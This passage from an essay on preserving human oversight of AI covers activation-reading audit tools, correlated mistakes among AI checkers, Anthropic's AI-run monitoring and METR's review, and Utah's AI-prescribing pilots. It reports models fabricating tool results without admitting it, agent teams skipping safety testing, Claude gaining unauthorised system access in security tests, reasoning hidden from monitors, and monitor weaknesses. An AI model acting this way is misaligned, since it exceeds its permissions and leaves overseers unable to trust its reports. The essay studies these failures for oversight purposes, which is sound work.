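One task was to reveal knowledge that the model had but couldn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to identify a blogger's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book, wording each request in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, so the descriptions brought out information that ordinary questions did not. But Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with a capable model might learn as much by asking it to read the text.

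Another task tested whether a description of Qwen's activations could reveal the cause of a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen chose that answer, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. Scores on the task improved early in the tool's training but not after that, and a better design didn't help either. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, which is often what an investigator most wants to know.

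For the remaining task, the researchers gave Qwen clerical jobs that were impossible because a tool was broken. Qwen sometimes invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. Such descriptions would be very valuable to an overseer, but scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the task to compare designs.

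Rewarding accurate statements at the end of training reduced the number of false ones, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague. With longer training, the tool became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method Qwen had used on a mathematics problem, even while its reconstruction score kept rising. A developer who watched only that score would have thought the tool was still improving.

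Language models, rather than people, read most of the descriptions in these tests. So there is no human baseline, and nobody knows how many more errors examiners would catch with the tool, or whether less skilled examiners would benefit more or less than skilled ones.

Auditors may also have to use a translation tool on a model it wasn't trained for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on twelve modified models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The tool had been trained on the original models, and its descriptions contained the secret word at only 14% to 27% of the positions examined. That might be enough for an auditor who reads many descriptions and notices a recurring word. It would be too little for one who can read only a few, which is a serious problem because translating every position in a long record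 is too expensive.

Other researchers train a model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that such models matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that more specialised training can create blind spots for particular concepts. An office that trained its tool on the problem it cared about most could therefore make the tool worse at detecting that problem.

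### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure has to allow for this. In simplified form, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

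where $A$ is how often two models give the same answer and $E$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would do so.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1%, so $E$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa$ is about 0.71, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree.

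Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. An AI checker may therefore approve an answer because it would have made the same mistake. In another 2025 study, Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Buying the checker from another supplier may therefore help less than expected.

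These results support Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check, but they don't establish that the effect is as large as the economic model requires. The tests mostly used questions with fixed answers, and a model that gets a question wrong may still detect the mistake when it has access to evidence and instructions to look for faults.

Checkers can also fail together because of how an organisation divides the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program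 could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people for $108,000, which was over the $100,000 limit for the whole group. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

Teams of agents generally wrote programs that missed more sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and five points or less with another two.

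The agents in teams kept to their own parts of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did. Across the models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. That is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, since teams that tested less may have differed in other ways. Srinivasan and colleagues also relied on a Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour from their records.

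Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write a safety document worked much better. The gap also varied by task. When teams built a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. An institution therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or a team's record on a different task, to predict how well the team will check its work.

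### Why tools may miss a growing share

In the worked example, the tool stops making up for lost skill when the share of errors it can't detect gets too high. That share could rise even if the tool gets no worse, because developers fix the errors they can find.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month, and the tool can't detect 25 of them. Its developers use the tool to guide training and remove 80% of the errors it can detect. The next version makes 15 errors that the tool can detect and the same 25 that it can't, so the share it can't detect rises from 25% to 62.5%. Together, the tool and the weakened examiner caught 72% of the first version's errors, but they catch only 51% of the next version's.

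The system is still safer in one respect, because the number of errors that nobody catches has fallen from 28 a month to about 20. But the office has become worse at judging the system, because its staff see far fewer errors and may conclude that almost none remain. This would matter most if the uncaught errors were also the most harmful, or if the office gave the system more important work because of its apparently good record.

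Two other reasons to expect the share to rise are that capable models make similar mistakes and that the way models reason is changing. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, tools that read text will have less of it to check.

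Better tools could reduce the invisible share again. A tool that reads activations may catch problems that leave no trace in the text, and its mistakes may differ from those of a model that reads only the answer. Whether institutions can keep the invisible share low is therefore an open question. They can investigate it only if they can find errors without the tool, for example by having a skilled examiner work through a random sample.

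### Checking AI with AI at Anthropic

Anthropic already depends on AI to check AI, because people could not read even a small part of what its models produce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company used AI agents to find records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, then examined about 141,000 records and found three incidents.

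In August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the agents had overlooked a set of records containing a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records. At a minute each, one person would have needed more than 75 years to review them. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

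No team of people could have done the second search. But the first search failed in the way described in the worked example, since no checker can find an error in a record it never receives. The gap was discovered because staff were preparing evidence for an outside evaluator. Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of incident nobody has recognised, especially when one Claude model is reviewing another's work.

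Researchers also examine about 50 cases a week from Anthropic's internal use of AI agents. Automated monitors select the cases, but they don't cover all of that use. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing the monitors and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A skilled person with enough time could therefore still find faults that the company's own checks had missed.

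In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The report included a review of that assessment by Claude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed it for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

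Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication, though it did neither. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their judgement is a reason not to rely on AI checkers alone to keep pace. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, that reason weakens with each more capable model, whether or not the checking improves.

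Anthropic's interpretability researchers are also cautious about their own tools. Lindsey says the team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. When the team uses interpretability to investigate a single incident, a researcher can check a doubtful description against the rest of the record and run further experiments on the model. Nobody has time to do this for each of the millions of conversations a monitor covers, so people have to choose a few to examine closely and know enough to recognise a wrong description.

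## How institutions can keep the ability to oversee, and what it costs

People can recognise a wrong answer from an AI tool only if they keep some of the skill that the tool lets them stop using. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures that could help, and call for more research on how to support people who oversee AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that software that divides work between people and AI agents should sometimes give people a task because they need the practice. Researchers have tested some of these measures in other settings, but several are still only proposals.

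### Practice without the machine

Airlines have dealt with this problem the longest. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued voluntary guidance encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because constant autopilot use could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, which would make it hard to tell whether the guidance had worked.

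Recent practice seems to matter. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that practice made the difference. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position than controlling it, so practice has to include mental tasks as well as manual ones. For example, if a model selects the returns that a tax examiner audits by hand, the examiner gets no practice at deciding which returns to audit.

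An office can keep its staff in practice during normal work by reserving a share of cases for people. It should pick these cases at random. Otherwise managers would be tempted to keep only the ones the model handles badly, and examiners would lose touch with ordinary returns. The office can also use a random share to see what the model misses. Nobody has established how large the share needs to be. The Polish endoscopists did almost half their procedures without AI and still found fewer adenomas, though AI may not have been the cause.

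Reserving cases for human examiners can harm the people those cases affect. Suppose examiners get 8% of cases wrong and the model gets 3% wrong. An office that handles 100,000 cases a year and reserves 10% for examiners will make about 500 more mistakes a year than if it automated them all. The office can avoid many of these mistakes if the examiner decides each reserved case first, the model then runs on it, and the office reviews any case where they disagree. Examiners still get practice this way, and the office gets a record of where they and the model differ.

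### Exercises with the system switched off

Individual practice doesn't show whether an institution's staff, files and procedures would work together if the system failed. Hospitals find out when their electronic records go down. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 reports of safety problems during these outages. In almost half, there was no fallback procedure or staff hadn't followed it.

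An exercise could reveal these gaps earlier. A tax office might have one team spend two days choosing returns without the model's scores, using only manuals and old files. Observers would note what the team couldn't find, whom it had to ask and how long each decision took. An agency that pays benefits could run the exercise on closed cases to avoid delaying payments. If AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, had worked in spreadsheets for a week each year, it would probably have discovered its problem while it still had the software and its key user.

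Exercises mainly protect institutional memory, but they can also test who has authority. Knight Capital's staff lost 45 minutes partly because they had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and a rehearsal would have made someone decide who could give that order. The hospital reports are good evidence that written procedures aren't enough, though they don't show how much exercises help. Exercises slow work for a few days and take time to plan.

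### Work that teaches beginners

Neither measure helps a recruit who never learned the job very much. Tomašev and colleagues propose software that tracks what each junior employee can do and gives them tasks slightly beyond it. An AI agent would start by doing part of the task or providing a template, then help less as the employee improved. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch an AI agent work, which fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it.

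They haven't tested the proposal. The experiments with programmers and students partly support the idea behind it, since people who did more of the reasoning themselves generally learned more. But an employer would have to give juniors the simple, repetitive tasks that are cheapest to automate, and pay senior staff to correct the results. It would also lose part of what it spent on training whenever a trained employee left for a competitor. These costs make training beginners one of the easiest measures to cut, and the damage may not appear until the senior staff retire.

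### Making reviewers think before they approve

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to start from it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's, or letting them choose whether to see it at all. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think*. People made decisions about replacing ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. An institution that chooses software by how much its staff like it may therefore choose the design that does least to keep them from following wrong advice.

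Too many interruptions cause approval fatigue, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that the software require a justification only when stakes or uncertainty are high. This saves attention, but it can miss cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

Planted errors can help with those. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Errors in a very reliable risk model are at least that rare. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 returns, an examiner who reviews 2,000 a year will see an error about once every five years. Planting a wrong score in one of every 100 returns would give the examiner 20 a year to catch, and managers could offer a break or retraining to anyone who missed several.

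The office must remove planted errors before they affect a taxpayer, and staff may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each case while approving just as many. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Staff who expected that might leave each case open longer without reading it more carefully.

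These measures protect skill and attention, but they take time. An examiner who has fifteen seconds per case cannot decide before seeing the software's output, even if the software requires it.

### Buying the tool and its checker separately

An institution can also buy the tool that checks its AI system from a different supplier than the system itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models could make many systems fail together. A separate supplier also has less reason to hide the system's faults, and the institution can replace one supplier without losing both products.

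Separate suppliers give less protection against shared mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest the same is true of language models from different companies.

A buyer should therefore measure how often the tool and its checker miss the same errors. Suppose a tool finds 80 of 100 known errors. Checker A finds 85, but only five of the 20 that the tool missed. Checker B finds 70, including 12 of those 20. A finds more errors on its own, but the tool and A together miss 15, while the tool and B together miss eight. To run this test, the buyer needs a set of errors that people found without either product, which is another reason to keep some cases for people. The buyer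 also has to pay for two contracts and give two companies access to its data.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

An institution that automates a task has to decide how quickly to reduce human review. Utah is testing a schedule that depends mainly on the number of patients. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for adults with mild to moderate acne. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The review has three stages:

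1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For a further stage covering about 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in $n$ independent cases, the highest error rate $p$ that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

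$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. After 600, it could still be about 0.5%, or one patient in 200. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations, but agreement is weaker evidence than patients' results, especially if the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment.

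Fadul is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI's output be responsible for approving it. The state provides some outside supervision, and Nolla sends it monthly reports on patient numbers and any outcomes it observes. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's output, which gives the company a financial reason to find mistakes.

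An earlier Utah pilot shows how the choice of measure can make a system look better. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to help renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It planned for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician then reviewed the cases the first had not approved, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals the first physician had approved, and a second physician might have disagreed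 with some of those.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the state had already built many suggested safeguards into the pilot and would involve the board more in future. KSL reports that the state did include board members in developing Nolla's pilot.

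### What should bring fuller review back?

News accounts of the Nolla pilot describe when review becomes lighter, but not what would make it stricter again. The agreement requires all parties, including the company, to sign any change to the safety protocol. A condition for returning to stricter review would therefore take effect faster if it were written into the protocol at the start than if it were negotiated after a problem.

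Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician samples 50. Normally 1% contain a serious error, but a faulty update raises this to 3%. If two errors in a weekly sample trigger a full review, the chance of triggering one is 44% in the first week and about 90% within four weeks. By then, the AI could have issued about 120 prescriptions with serious errors. The rule would also cause a false alarm in about 9% of normal weeks. Sampling 200 prescriptions and requiring five errors to trigger a review would raise the chance of catching the problem in the first week to about 70% and reduce false alarms to about 5%, but it would take four times as much of the physician's time.

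An institution could also restore full review without waiting for statistics, after a serious injury, a change of model, or an extension to new drugs or patients. Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions, and Fadul hopes the acne service will one day treat patients from age 13. A good record of treating acne in adults would be weak evidence that the service could do either well. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They propose withdrawing an agent's permissions automatically if its record suddenly worsens or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour.

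Fuller review also requires more physicians. At five minutes each, reviewing 50 prescriptions a week takes about four hours, while reviewing 1,000 takes 83 hours, the work of two full-time physicians. A company that employs only enough physicians to review the sample can't return to full review when the trigger condition is met, so it would have to stop prescribing or keep reviewers on call.

### What it costs to keep people in practice

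Suppose a case costs $50 to handle manually and $5 to automate. If an office keeps a share $m$ of its cases manual, the average cost is

$$50m + 5(1-m) = 5 + 45m$$

If 10% of cases are handled manually, the average cost is $9.50 a case. That is 81% less than handling every case manually, but 90% more than automating every case. At 100,000 cases a year, the manual work adds $450,000 to the annual cost of full automation. If an examiner can handle 1,000 cases a year, the 10,000 manual cases are enough for 50 examiners to spend a fifth of their working time practicing.

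| Share done manually | Average cost if automation costs $5 | Average cost if automation costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $7.25 | $3.45 |
| 10% | $9.50 | $5.90 |
| 20% | $14.00 | $10.80 |
| All | $50.00 | $50.00 |

When automation gets cheaper, the extra cost of keeping 10% of cases manual rises only from $4.50 to $4.90 a case. But the office now pays nearly six times as much as one that automates everything, compared with less than twice as much before. Managers may therefore feel more pressure to drop the manual work, even though the office has become much cheaper to run.

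A firm with competitors feels this sooner. If a rival automates everything and charges $8 a case, a firm with costs of $9.50 a case loses $1.50 on each one if it matches that price. Few customers will pay extra, because they can't easily see that the firm would cope better with a failure. The firm may also bear only part of the harm from a failure, as Catalini and colleagues point out for unverified work.

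A common rule would help, because if every firm had to keep 10% of cases manual, none could undercut the others by dropping manual work. Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", checks that nobody may skip for certain kinds of task. The rule would work only if an inspector could confirm that people did the work, and if customers couldn't move to a supplier outside the rule's reach. It would waste money on work that is easy to verify or safe to suspend. It could also fix the share at 10% when 2% or 30% would be right, since nobody has measured how much practice people need. A rule that instead required firms to pass a test of unaided performance would let them find the cheapest way to pass.

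If a legislature sees that a tax office spends $450,000 on work a machine could do, it may cut the funding, so the office would have to explain what the money buys.

### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products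 such as medical devices. A model that ranks tax returns may not count as high-risk.

The Act therefore protects information, tools and authority fairly directly. It protects skill less well because it doesn't require regular unaided practice, and an overseer who is competent when appointed may lose that competence later. Mitchell and colleagues note that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is asked at each decision. Green's criticism of human review applies if an agency appoints an overseer but allows too little time. Six months of logs would not have covered all of Robodebt, which ran for more than four years.

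Two US state laws cover the companies that develop the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

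| Law | What it mainly protects | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information, tools and authority for overseers of high-risk systems | Regular practice, enough time per case, long-term institutional memory |
| New York's RAISE Act | Information about developers' plans and serious incidents | Skilled staff with time to interpret it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Information that someone outside the company has checked | A supply of auditors able to judge the evidence |

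Both state laws should give officials a record of incidents and safety plans that they can compare from year to year. But they regulate AI developers, so they do nothing to help a benefits agency's caseworkers or an audit firm's junior auditors keep their skills. The Illinois audits will also depend on a profession whose largest UK firms hadn't measured whether their automated tools improved their work.

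The stall-training rule that followed the Buffalo crash required pilots to practice, so an airline couldn't comply just by appointing qualified pilots and writing a procedure. A similar rule could preserve skills at automated agencies by requiring them to run an exercise each year with the system switched off and give the results to an outside auditor.
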